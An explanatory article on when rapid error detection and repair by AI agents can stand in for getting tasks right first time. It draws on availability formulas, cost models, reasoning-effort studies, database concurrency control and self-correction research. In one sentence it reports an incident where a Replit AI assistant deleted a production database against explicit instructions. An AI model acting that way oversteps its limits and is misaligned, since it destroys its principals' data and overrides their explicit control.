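# When rapid self-correction can replace getting it right the first time

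## What first-pass reliability and fast repair mean

First-pass reliability is the share of attempts at a task that are correct before anyone repairs them. An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading the results. An agent with poor first-pass reliability can still be good enough for a job, as long as the agent or somebody watching it notices the errors and undoes them before they do lasting harm. Software engineers have argued since about 2001 that quick repair can make up for frequent failure. How far this argument applies to agents depends on the task and where the agent does it.

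Suppose a coding agent writes a function that rounds the tax on an invoice incorrectly. It is working in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software that no customer uses. A test fails, and the agent reads the message, corrects the rounding and runs the test again, all within a minute. Later, the agent makes the same mistake in a live billing system where no test covers rounding, and nobody notices for a month. Correcting the code again takes a minute, but that doesn't fix the thousands of wrong invoices the company has already sent, the payments customers have made on them, or the amounts some of those customers have copied into their own accounts.

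The agent's first pass was equally bad in both places, and it edited the code equally fast. Much of the difference comes from detection latency, the time (or number of steps) between making an error and noticing it, which was under a minute in the sandbox and a month in the billing system. The rest comes from what the error affected before anyone noticed it. Recovery rate is the share of errors that somebody notices and fully undoes, so correcting the code is not enough for the billing error to count as recovered. It is enough for the sandbox error, which is also a self-recovery because the agent needed no outside help.

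The two main ways to undo an action are a rollback and a compensating action. A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, known as a checkpoint. A compensating action is a new action that offsets the old one when a rollback can't reverse it. For example, if money has already left a customer's account, the company needs to issue a refund. Delay can also make an error compound, which means it makes later errors more likely or more damaging. If the finance team sets next year's prices from the wrong invoice totals, the company has to correct both the totals and the prices.

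### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers use three words for what went wrong in the billing system, "failure", "error" and "fault", and the differences between them matter for repair. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

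In the billing system, the fault is the bad rounding rule. It stays dormant until an invoice's tax needs rounding, and then it produces an error, a wrong total in the database. The failure occurs when an invoice with that total reaches a customer.

Whether a defect counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For the agent, the bad function is an error while it is in the agent's working files, and handing it over is the agent's failure. For the billing system that receives it, the same function is a fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe this as a chain, in which the failure of one component becomes a fault in the larger system.

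Many errors never cause a failure. A redundant component may catch them, the program may overwrite the bad value, or nobody may ever need that part of the state. Fast repair corrects an error before it causes a failure, so an agent that fixes its function before handing it over has made an error but has not failed. An error is latent when it is present but has not yet shown any effect. Avižienis and colleagues instead call an error latent until it is detected, so by their definition the billing error stayed latent all month, even while wrong invoices were going out.

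In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) apply the 2004 definition of an error to agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents' errors include misread instructions, wrong tool calls and repeated actions that stall progress. For each error, the researchers record when it began, when the agent showed that it had recognised the problem, and when the problem was gone. In one example, an agent looking up flights on an airline's site clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and types the airport code there at step 4. It recognises the mistake at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. Counting from step 3, detection took two steps and recovery took five.

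Sometimes an agent recovers without ever recognizing its error. It may flip back and forth between two product pages, learn nothing, and then pick the right product and move on. Duan and colleagues count that as self-recovery too. They also count an error as recovered once it no longer obstructs the task, even if the agent only found a valid detour around it. This is a weaker standard than undoing every effect of the error. The two standards give much the same result for a mistyped airport code, but not for a payment to the wrong person, because an agent can send a second, correct payment and finish its task without getting the first one back.

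### Equal availability, unequal failures

The usual way of trading failures against repairs is through availability, the fraction of time for which a system is working. Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it takes on average to get it working again. Then

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Two systems can reach the same availability in very different ways.

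| | Fails rarely, recovers slowly | Fails often, recovers fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to failure | 999 hours | 999 minutes |
| Mean time to repair | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Availability | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Failures in a year | about 9 | about 526 |
| Downtime in a year | about 8.8 hours | about 8.8 hours |

When repairs are short compared with the time between failures, the fraction of time lost is close to the mean time to repair divided by the mean time to failure. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) conclude in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* that cutting repair time tenfold therefore reduces lost time as much as making failures ten times rarer. An engineer can work on whichever is easier. For a coding agent, that may well be repair. Running the tests every six minutes instead of every hour takes a small change to its instructions, and nobody knows of a small change that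 makes a model err a tenth as often.

There is even a case for preferring the system that fails more often when availability is equal. In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), Fox pointed to a 280-minute outage of most of eBay's services that April. One six-minute outage a week would have given eBay about the same availability (312 minutes of downtime over a year), but each outage would have affected far fewer users and probably none would have made the news. Candea and colleagues cite a supporting study of user behaviour, which found that at equal availability, users perceived sites with shorter, more frequent outages as more available.

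This advantage depends on the kind of work. Candea and colleagues note that internet services mostly handle large numbers of short requests, so an interruption destroys very little. A user who loses a web page can reload it, but an agent interrupted four hours into a job with no checkpoint loses all four hours of work.

### Harm that outlasts the repair

The formula includes only time. Suppose every failure also causes $100 of irreversible damage in addition to the downtime. At the same availability of 99.9%, the system that fails rarely then costs its owner about $900 a year in such damage, and the system that fails often costs about $53,000. Faster repair does not narrow that gap, because this damage grows with the number of failures, not their length.

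If one failure does enough damage, the frequency of failures hardly matters either. Say an agent deletes a company's customer records, and the website is back online ten minutes later with empty tables. A monitor that checks only whether the site responds will report 99.998% availability for the year. By the strict definition in Avižienis and colleagues, the outage is still going on because the service is still incorrect. If nobody can rebuild the records, the outage never ends, and mean time to repair is not a meaningful number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar recent incident, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

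For this reason, the 2004 vocabulary separates several properties. Availability is readiness for correct service, reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can do well on one and badly on another. Rabanser and colleagues make the same separation for agents. To compute a safety score, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from one. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average. That seems right, but their safety score is itself an average over tasks, so someone still has to check the worst cases individually.

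### Recovery-oriented computing and the web operators

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford developed the case for repair over prevention, which they called recovery-oriented computing. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that designers of internet services had put too much effort into avoiding failures and too little into repairing them. One reason was scale. Google's search cluster then had about 8,000 machines, so a memory fault that struck only 1% of them in a year still caused more than one breakdown a week. Another reason was human error, which better hardware does not prevent. In the field studies they collected, it accounted for around half of failures in many kinds of system.

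*Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), by Patterson and a larger group, treats hardware faults, bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with rather than problems to solve. Fox added that repair time is easier to measure than time to failure. Disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which hardly any customer could check, whereas anyone can break a system on purpose and time the repair. The same group was building an undo function around an email server so that operators could experiment and learn from mistakes without permanent damage. The group also considered automation important. According to Fox's later summary of the project, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, the best availability achieved in practice was 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and no system can reach that if a human must take part in every operational decision.

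None of them thought that speed alone was enough. Brown and Patterson also wanted systems that detect problems before they spread, find latent errors before they accumulate, and survive further failures during a repair. They wanted engineers to test the repair mechanisms regularly in live operation, because recovery code is hard to test and therefore often broken. They presented this approach as a complement to prevention. Candea and colleagues explained why it suits software. Civil engineers in California have to design buildings to withstand earthquakes, while a programmer can let a structure collapse and replace it milliseconds later, if nobody notices in between. Mistakes by an agent that only edits files in a sandbox can be repaired in the same way. Once the agent can send emails or move money, some of its mistakes may affect people before they can be repaired.

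By 2010 the idea had reached the people who ran large websites. Allspaw (2010), in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, drew on his work at Etsy and Flickr to argue that recovering quickly matters more than failing rarely (MTBF is mean time between failures). He borrowed a colleague's comparison between a Jeep, which breaks down often but can be fixed by its owner with the tools supplied, and a Rolls-Royce, which rarely breaks down but then spends a long time with the manufacturer. He thought web operators should build Jeeps, and that staged software releases were already helping them do it. The words in brackets in his title allow for failures that should never happen, such as accidental data loss. One reader objected that it also depends on the customer, since large companies get angry about a live bug even when it is fixed before the meeting about it.

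In 2017 Allspaw added a note at the top of the post retracting part of it. He now held that averages of repair time make no sense, because incidents are not comparable and people can argue endlessly about when one began. In the billing error, if the clock starts when somebody notices, the repair took a minute and availability for the year is above 99.999%. If it starts with the first wrong invoice, the repair took a month and availability is about 92%. His original point still holds for any single incident, where a shorter repair is better, but the correction undermines the habit of judging a system by one average.

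The industry had meanwhile adopted such an average. In 2014, DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, made mean time to recover one of its measures. In 2023 it limited the measure to failures caused by a software change, because the old version also counted events such as a power cut at a data centre (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*).

DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* also found no evidence that AI use reduces the harm done by instability, meaning failed changes and unplanned fixes. Heavier AI use went together with more instability, and instability still went together with worse products and more burnout. This counts moderately against the simple argument that teams using AI can tolerate more failed releases because they fix them so fast. The evidence is limited because the data are survey answers, the test used AI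 adoption as a stand-in for quick fixes without measuring repair speed directly, and 61% of respondents had never let an AI work as an agent. Repair was also often slow. Only about a fifth of respondents said they usually restore service within an hour, and roughly 15% said they need more than a week.

### Who has to choose

The person who sets an agent's working rules faces the choice first, when deciding which systems the agent can reach, which commands it may run without approval, and whether its code must pass tests before it goes live. No one yet knows which step will go wrong, so these decisions have to rest on general facts about the task, such as whether backups exist, how soon someone would notice a mistake, and what a mistake could affect. Whoever monitors the running agent must also decide whether to step in when an error appears or wait for the agent to fix it, as Duan and colleagues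 describe.

The agent chooses again at every step whether to act at once or check first. It knows details that the rule-setter didn't, though it can misjudge them. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to report a confidence that matches how often they succeed, so that users can decide whether to act on the result, verify it or defer. An agent could make the same decision using its own confidence and an estimate of how much harm an undetected mistake would do. In the billing system, the rule-setter could have required a test for every change to how the company calculates an invoice. Without that rule, the agent could still have noticed that no test covered the function it was working on, and spent a minute writing one.

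## How to work out whether fast repair is enough

Fast repair is enough for a task when preventing mistakes would take more resources than it saves. Working this out requires estimating the average loss from a mistake, including mistakes nobody ever fixes, and the resources needed to make fewer of them.

### The formula

An error that somebody notices and fully undoes still does harm while it stands, and repairing it takes work. If the error does h dollars of harm an hour and stands for S hours, and the repair costs R dollars, the total cost is hS + R. S starts when the agent makes the error, so it includes the time it takes to detect and repair it. R includes the cost of writing the fix, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of how agents spend their budgets, also counts checking the work, locating the error and checking again afterwards.

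An error that nobody ever undoes costs H, the entire lasting loss. If q is the recovery rate, the average error costs

B = q(hS + R) + (1 − q)H

Suppose the agent errs with probability p when it acts at once, and with the lower probability p′ when it takes extra care, for example by reasoning for longer or waiting for a reviewer. Call the price of that care V. Acting at once then costs pB on average, and acting carefully costs V + p′B. Care is the cheaper option when

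(p − p′)B > V

Fast repair is enough if V is larger than the left-hand side. The agent's owner bears V on every task, including those the agent would have got right without it, but B only when there is an error.

### Two worked cases

Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 40% of tasks when it acts immediately and on 10% when it is careful (these figures are invented for illustration). In one case it writes code in a sandbox, and in the other it carries out a live data migration, moving a company's customer records to a new database while the business is running.

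| | Sandbox code | Live data migration |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, q | 98% | 90% |
| Harm per hour, h | $0 | $200 |
| Hours the error stands, S | makes no difference | 5 |
| Repair cost, R | $2 | $500 |
| Loss if nobody undoes it, H | $50 | $50,000 |
| Average cost of an error, B | $2.96 | $6,350 |
| Most that care is worth, 0.30 × B | $0.89 | $1,905 |

For the sandbox, B is 0.98 × $2 plus 0.02 × $50. For the migration, B is 0.90 × ($1,000 + $500) plus 0.10 × $50,000.

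In the sandbox, running an existing test for a few cents is worth it, but asking a colleague to spend ten minutes reading the code is not. Before the migration, the company could reasonably spend up to $1,905 on rehearsing the move with a copy of the data, provided the rehearsal cuts the error rate from 40% to 10%.

The one error in ten that nobody undoes contributes $5,000 of the migration's B of $6,350, so faster repair helps little. Halving S, from five hours to two and a half, cuts B by $450. Raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99%, perhaps by making sure that the backup can be restored, cuts it by $4,365. Noticing errors sooner can also raise the recovery rate, because backups expire and customers spend money they received by mistake.

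Better recovery also reduces how much it is worth spending to prevent errors. With a recovery rate of 99%, B falls to $1,985 and the company should pay at most $596 for the same reduction in errors. A rehearsal costing $1,000 would be worth buying before the company improved its backups, but not afterwards.

### What extra care costs in practice

Researchers have measured V for coding agents, mostly by varying reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks while it works. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) studied 90 runs in which agents built the same online board for team meetings from one detailed specification. A person checked each result against 14 criteria and, when something failed, described the symptom to the agent without suggesting a fix.

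Mehta compared two effort settings, High and xHigh, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 runs at each. Five runs (28%) met every criterion on the first try at High, compared with 16 (89%) at xHigh. The median cost rose by 9% in the plain setup, 21% with a prompt asking for polished visual design, and 29% with a tool for testing the application in a browser.

The chance of an imperfect first try thus fell from 0.72 to 0.11, a drop of 0.61. Dividing the extra cost of care by 0.61 gives the break-even value of B, which is about 15% of the cost of a run if care adds 9% to that cost, and about 48% if it adds 29%. Care saved money when fixing an imperfect run cost more than the break-even value, which was somewhere between 45 cents and $2.

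The cost of human involvement alone would usually exceed the threshold. Mehta's costs cover the whole session, including the agent's own work on repairs, so the threshold applies only to the other costs of an error, such as the evaluator's time and any delay. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) price a user's time at the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, 45 cents buys 48 seconds and $2 buys less than four minutes, which is little time to find a fault, describe it and check the fix.

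The average hides large differences between setups:

| Setup (6 runs at each setting) | Perfect first tries, High to xHigh | Median cost, High to xHigh | Care pays once an imperfect run costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 to 6 | $3.06 to $3.33 | $0.41 |
| Browser testing tool | 3 to 6 | $4.34 to $5.59 | $2.50 |
| Full design prompt | 0 to 4 | $4.28 to $5.17 | $1.34 |
| One-paragraph design prompt | 1 to 1 | $4.14 to $4.73 | no amount |

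Mehta ran the one-paragraph prompt some weeks after the rest and left it out of the pooled figures. With that prompt, extra effort cost 14% more and did not improve first-try reliability. Six runs are too few to trust any single row, but the table gives reason not to apply a threshold from one setup to another.

The browser testing tool was a poor form of care. It raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh without making the software more reliable. At High, perfect runs were more common with the tool by one run in six, but that difference could easily be chance. Even if the gain were real, the tool would save money only if an imperfect run cost more than $7.68, the price of two and a half runs. The tool let the agent view the application, but the most common fault was that the application failed to build or start in its container, the isolated package used to deploy it. That happened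 on the first attempt in 40 of the 90 runs, leaving the agent no page to view.

A model in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) leads to the same kind of inequality and shows the same point in general terms. Its checks can catch only errors that a step inherits from earlier steps, so even a perfect check has limited value if most errors arise within the step itself.

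Mehta's study covers one application, one evaluator and, for the effort comparison, one model. Anthropic has since released three newer Opus models. Mehta also assigned the conditions rather than randomising them. The difference between 5 and 16 perfect runs is hard to put down to chance, but the 15–48% threshold is only a rough guide for similar work.

On harder tasks, care has cost much more. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave two newer Anthropic models 25 difficult repairs to open-source software. Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort and 19 at high effort, and its cost per solved task rose from $1.76 to $2.32. Averaged over all 25 attempts, its cost rose from $0.84 to $1.76 per attempt, so the extra care paid off only if a failure cost more than about $3.30, nearly four times the price of a low-effort attempt. Opus 5 solved 17 tasks at low effort and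 16 at the highest, while its cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $3.62, so no value of B could justify the extra effort.

Results for the newest models are similarly mixed. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rates of only two models, Opus 5.5 by 26.3 percentage points and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 by 13.5. The pass rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did not improve, although the cost of a run rose from $1.05 to $7.54.

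More effort can even make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise have solved. When Sun and colleagues raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. They ran each task only once per setting, so some of these reversals are luck, but a user who runs a task once faces the same luck.

Sun and colleagues also tested a policy that relies on repair. The agent starts at the lowest effort and tries again at the highest if the result fails an outside check. Across eight models and four benchmarks, the policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. On the command-line tasks, it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%, including the cost of second attempts.

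Fast repair depends on the outside check. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a policy that raised effort at signs of difficulty, without waiting for a verified failure. The policy raised effort on about two thirds of their tasks, although at low effort Sonnet 5 failed only about half of them and Opus 5 about a third. For Sonnet 5 the policy did about as well as always using the highest effort, and for Opus 5 it did worse than always using the lowest.

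V should include the cost of the user's waiting time as well as the provider's bill. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at the wage they assumed. That share would be much smaller for a user who does something else while the agent works.

### The same choice in databases

Database engineers have long faced a similar choice. Suppose two programs each read a stock count of 10, subtract one sale, and write back 9. The count should be 8, so the database has lost a sale. Pessimistic concurrency control prevents such collisions by having each program lock the records it needs, so any other program that needs them has to wait.

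In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) proposed letting every transaction, a group of reads and writes that belong together, run before checking for conflicts. Each transaction makes its changes on private copies. When it finishes, the database checks whether another transaction has meanwhile changed anything it read. If not, the copies replace the originals. If so, the database discards the copies and restarts the transaction.

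Locking is the careful option here, and V is the time spent managing locks and waiting for them. Optimistic control relies on repair instead, and conditions for repair are almost ideal. The check catches every conflict before any change becomes visible to others, so q is close to 1, h is zero, and a conflict only means running the transaction again. Kung and Robinson argued that locks may be necessary only in the worst case. They calculated that two simultaneous insertions into a large index, with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, would conflict with a probability below 0.0007. At that rate, locking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.07% of the time a rerun takes.

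They did not expect the optimistic method to work everywhere. A transaction that kept failing its check would get the whole database to itself until it finished, which is the most extreme form of locking. They called for a method with "just the right amount" of locking, depending on how likely conflicts are. How much restarts hurt performance matters too. Simulations cited by Rahm and Thomasian (1990) found that the two approaches performed similarly except when processors were very busy, because restarts then hurt performance more.

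Restarting an AI agent always wastes a lot of work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in parallel on ten workloads where they competed for the same files and services. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, because each agent held its locks through minutes of reasoning. Optimistic control was slower than sequential running and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for), because each conflict threw away all of an agent's work. Agents also act on live systems, where changes take effect immediately and there is no private copy to discard.

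Lyu and colleagues' own system lowers R instead. It notifies an agent when another agent has changed something the first one relied on, and the notified agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens. But *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking where a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate.

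An agent working alone can also limit how much it has to redo by checking its work at intervals and going back only to the last check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the expected amount of work, including checks and reruns. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step goes wrong 5% of the time, and a check takes as much work as two steps. Checking after every step makes the job take as much work as 316 steps, mostly because of the checks. Checking every 20 steps brings the total to 307, mostly because of the reruns. Checking every five steps brings it to 181. The formula assumes that the checker is perfect and that errors are independent.

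### Testing the assumptions

The inequality uses the same B for careful and hasty work. That would be wrong if care removed the obvious errors and left the hard-to-find ones. Suppose that in the migration, people recover only 70%, instead of 90%, of the errors that survive the rehearsal. Those errors then cost $16,050 each on average, and the value of care falls from $1,905 to $935. If the recovery rate for surviving errors fell to about 51%, care would be worth nothing, even though it still prevented three errors in four.

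Some evidence for this kind of shift comes from Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, which in 2025 examined code that GPT-5 wrote at different reasoning levels. More reasoning nearly eliminated some well-known security flaws and reduced severe bugs. But according to *Report: ChatGPT 5 Coding Gains Come at a Higher Cost*, an article on the findings, bugs caused by parts of a program running at the same time rose from 20% of all bugs to about 38%. Such bugs are often hard to reproduce. But a share can rise just because other bugs have disappeared, so the figures do not show that careful work creates more subtle bugs.

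In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. This compares different models, not careful and hasty work by the same model. Mehta's results suggest the opposite, but the evidence is weak because only three faults remained in the pooled xHigh runs. The agent fixed each one after a single message.

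Repeated attempts can fix far fewer errors than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. If an agent fixes 30% of its errors in one attempt, eight independent attempts would fix 94%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested repeated repair with two coding models, telling them after each failed attempt only that the work was still wrong. After eight rounds, the models had fixed 54–59% of their errors. Telling them once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong.

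Attempts are not independent because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 40%. If its tries were independent, it would solve 92% of tasks within five tries, but it can never solve more than half. A theorem in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that shared conditions of this kind can only lower the chance of success within a given number of tries. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) describes a real coding agent that solved 33.2% of tasks on one try and 49.5% within five fresh tries. Independent tries would have given 86.7%.

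Yang also argues that failed attempts left in an agent's working memory make the next attempt worse. His model matches one coding system's results almost exactly, but he sets its one free parameter from those same results, so the match is not evidence for his explanation. Whatever the cause, overestimating recovery is costly. In the migration, B is $4,410 at a recovery rate of 94% and $22,840 at 56%.

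Repair can also break things that worked. In one setting in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), making an agent repair its plans five times, whether or not they were valid, cut the share of valid plans from 72.7% to 9.7%. Another round helps only if the chance that the plan is wrong and gets fixed exceeds the chance that it is right and gets broken. R should include this damage.

The formula also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same software, and found that a request built on an unnoticed error failed about twice as often as one built on sound code. If the rate of harm rises over time, the earlier comparison between speed and recovery can reverse. Suppose the migration error did $200 of harm in its first hour and the hourly harm then doubled every hour. Five hours would cost $6,200 instead of $1,000. Halving S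 would then cut B by $4,680, while raising the recovery rate to 99% would cut it by $3,897.

H is often the hardest number to estimate. A customer's lost records and a patient's privacy have no market price, and the company running the agent may count only the part of the loss that it has to pay for. In Weinberger and Hozez, waiting time and other resources are reported separately "rather than silently converted into dollars", and the same caution makes sense here. It is often enough to find the value of H at which the decision changes. If the migration rehearsal costs $1,000, it is worth doing whenever H is above about $19,800, so people who disagree about whether the records are worth $50,000 or $5 million can still agree to rehearse.

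They may not agree to migrate. With H at $5 million, even the careful migration has an expected loss of about $50,000, which may be more than the new database is worth. The inequality compares two ways of doing the task and leaves out the option of not doing it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) includes that option, for an agent deciding whether to rely on stored information that may be out of date. It proves that a check is worth making only in a middle range of stakes. Below that range the agent should act whatever the result of the check, and above it the agent should hold back even if the information passes. The upper limit disappears only when the check uses few resources and never passes false information.

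## How often and how quickly AI agents fix their own mistakes

An agent can learn of a mistake from outside feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. Without such feedback, it can only reread its answer and judge it again using the same knowledge that produced the mistake. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. It has a poor record, although newer models do it well when an answer is easy to check.

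### Rereading without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only about a point on maths, but on multiple-choice questions about common sense it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options often looked plausible, and asking the model to review its answer probably pushed it to switch to one of them.

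Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that those experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5's maths score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help but fell to 74.7% without it. Checking only whether each answer was right, with no hint about what was wrong, was enough to produce the gain.

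Those models are now obsolete. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) still state that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence, but there are now clear exceptions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on satisfiability problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula piece by piece. A single review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

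The same models were much worse at correcting themselves when they couldn't easily check the answer. On multiple-choice questions from a set of hard reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%, so review lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the types of puzzle whose answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65, based on two other models' ratings of how verifiable each type was).

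Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often seem to check themselves along the way. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined these checks in eight reasoning models solving maths problems, by comparing each possible answer a model reached with the next one it reached. More than 90% of the checks only confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text the models generated, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Corrections were rare partly because many first answers were already right.

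Models could have found some of the errors they miss. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a blind spot, in which models correct an error presented as someone else's but miss the same error in their own output. The blind-spot rate, which measures this gap, averaged 64.5% across fourteen open-source models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89.3%. If agents have the same blind spot, reviewing an agent's work as though someone else had written it may help.

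*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* compared three models on school maths and found that the most accurate, DeepSeek, corrected a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku did. This has been read as evidence that better models are worse at correcting themselves. The proposed explanation is that a strong model's few remaining errors are deeper. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and a model can often fix a slip by redoing the calculation.

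The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five of them, so three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The experiment also had the models correct only their wrong answers, so it could not measure how often they would change right answers to wrong ones. A more useful result is that a model's judgment of its answer was a poor guide to whether it could fix that answer. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong when asked, yet corrected 29% when told to check and fix its solution.

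Repeatedly checking code for bugs can break programs that already work. In Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, two small models reviewed correct and faulty submissions to programming contests. They searched for bugs and tried to fix whatever they found, for up to 100 rounds, without running any tests or seeing their earlier edits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began with correct programs and made one edit at a time, each round broke a working program 29.3% of the time and repaired a broken one only 6.2% of the time. If those rates held in every round, the share of working programs would settle at 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%, however many worked at the start.

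When the model rewrote the whole file, it did less damage, breaking roughly as many programs as it repaired. In some runs it added and removed the same change endlessly, and some of these cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found an internal signal in the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that corresponded to treating a program as buggy. Suppressing this signal stopped the model from editing at all, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the faulty ones.

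### Repair after a failed test

An agent that relies on failed tests to find its mistakes has no reason to change programs that already pass. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how well GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fix the programs that fail, using four sets of Python and Java problems. Each model wrote several initial programs for a problem, then made up to ten attempts to fix the failing ones. In one condition it saw only a critique of its program, and in the other it saw the full history of its revisions.

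The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. By then, the programs that eventually recovered were already 46 percentage points ahead of those that never did. Among the programs that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of cases when it saw only the critique, and in about 49% when it saw the full history. Showing the model the full history did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on the hardest problems.

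The task affected recovery more than any other factor. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other initial programs for the same problem had passed. When a model can solve a problem some of the time, its failure is more likely to be a slip that feedback can correct. If every initial program fails, the model may lack a way to solve the problem, which a failure message doesn't provide.

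In many cases where a model successfully repairs its mistake, a fresh attempt might have worked just as well. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared the two methods on 164 short Python problems. For repair, the model was given its program and the error message, and had up to five attempts in all. For fresh attempts, it wrote five independent programs. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems by repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Of the other two models, one did better with repair and one did equally well either way.

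Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but this overstates its advantage. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-attempt method generated all five programs even when the first was right. Either method can stop early when tests are available.

All seven models in Arimbur's main experiment improved with repair on both problem sets. With tests to guide them, stronger models tended to repair a larger share of their failures, the reverse of the DeepSeek result. Llama 3.1 8B eventually fixed 29.6% of the programs it had got wrong, Llama 3.3 70B 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%. Qwen3 32B was an exception, since it started with the highest score but repaired only 40%.

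The content of the feedback makes a large difference. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models 32 problems from the coding site LeetCode that models had often failed. After each failure, the model received the error message or the failing test case, along with all its previous attempts. The table shows their results alongside Arimbur's.

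| Type of failure | Repaired, Arimbur | Improved at the next attempt, Zhang and Kothari |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | about 77% | not separated |
| Invalid syntax, or code that won't compile | about 66% | 88% (Java only) |
| Crash while running | not given as one group | 83% in Python, 24% in Java |
| Wrong output | about 45% | 34% in Python, 35% in Java |
| Too slow | not given | 19% in Python, 21% in Java |

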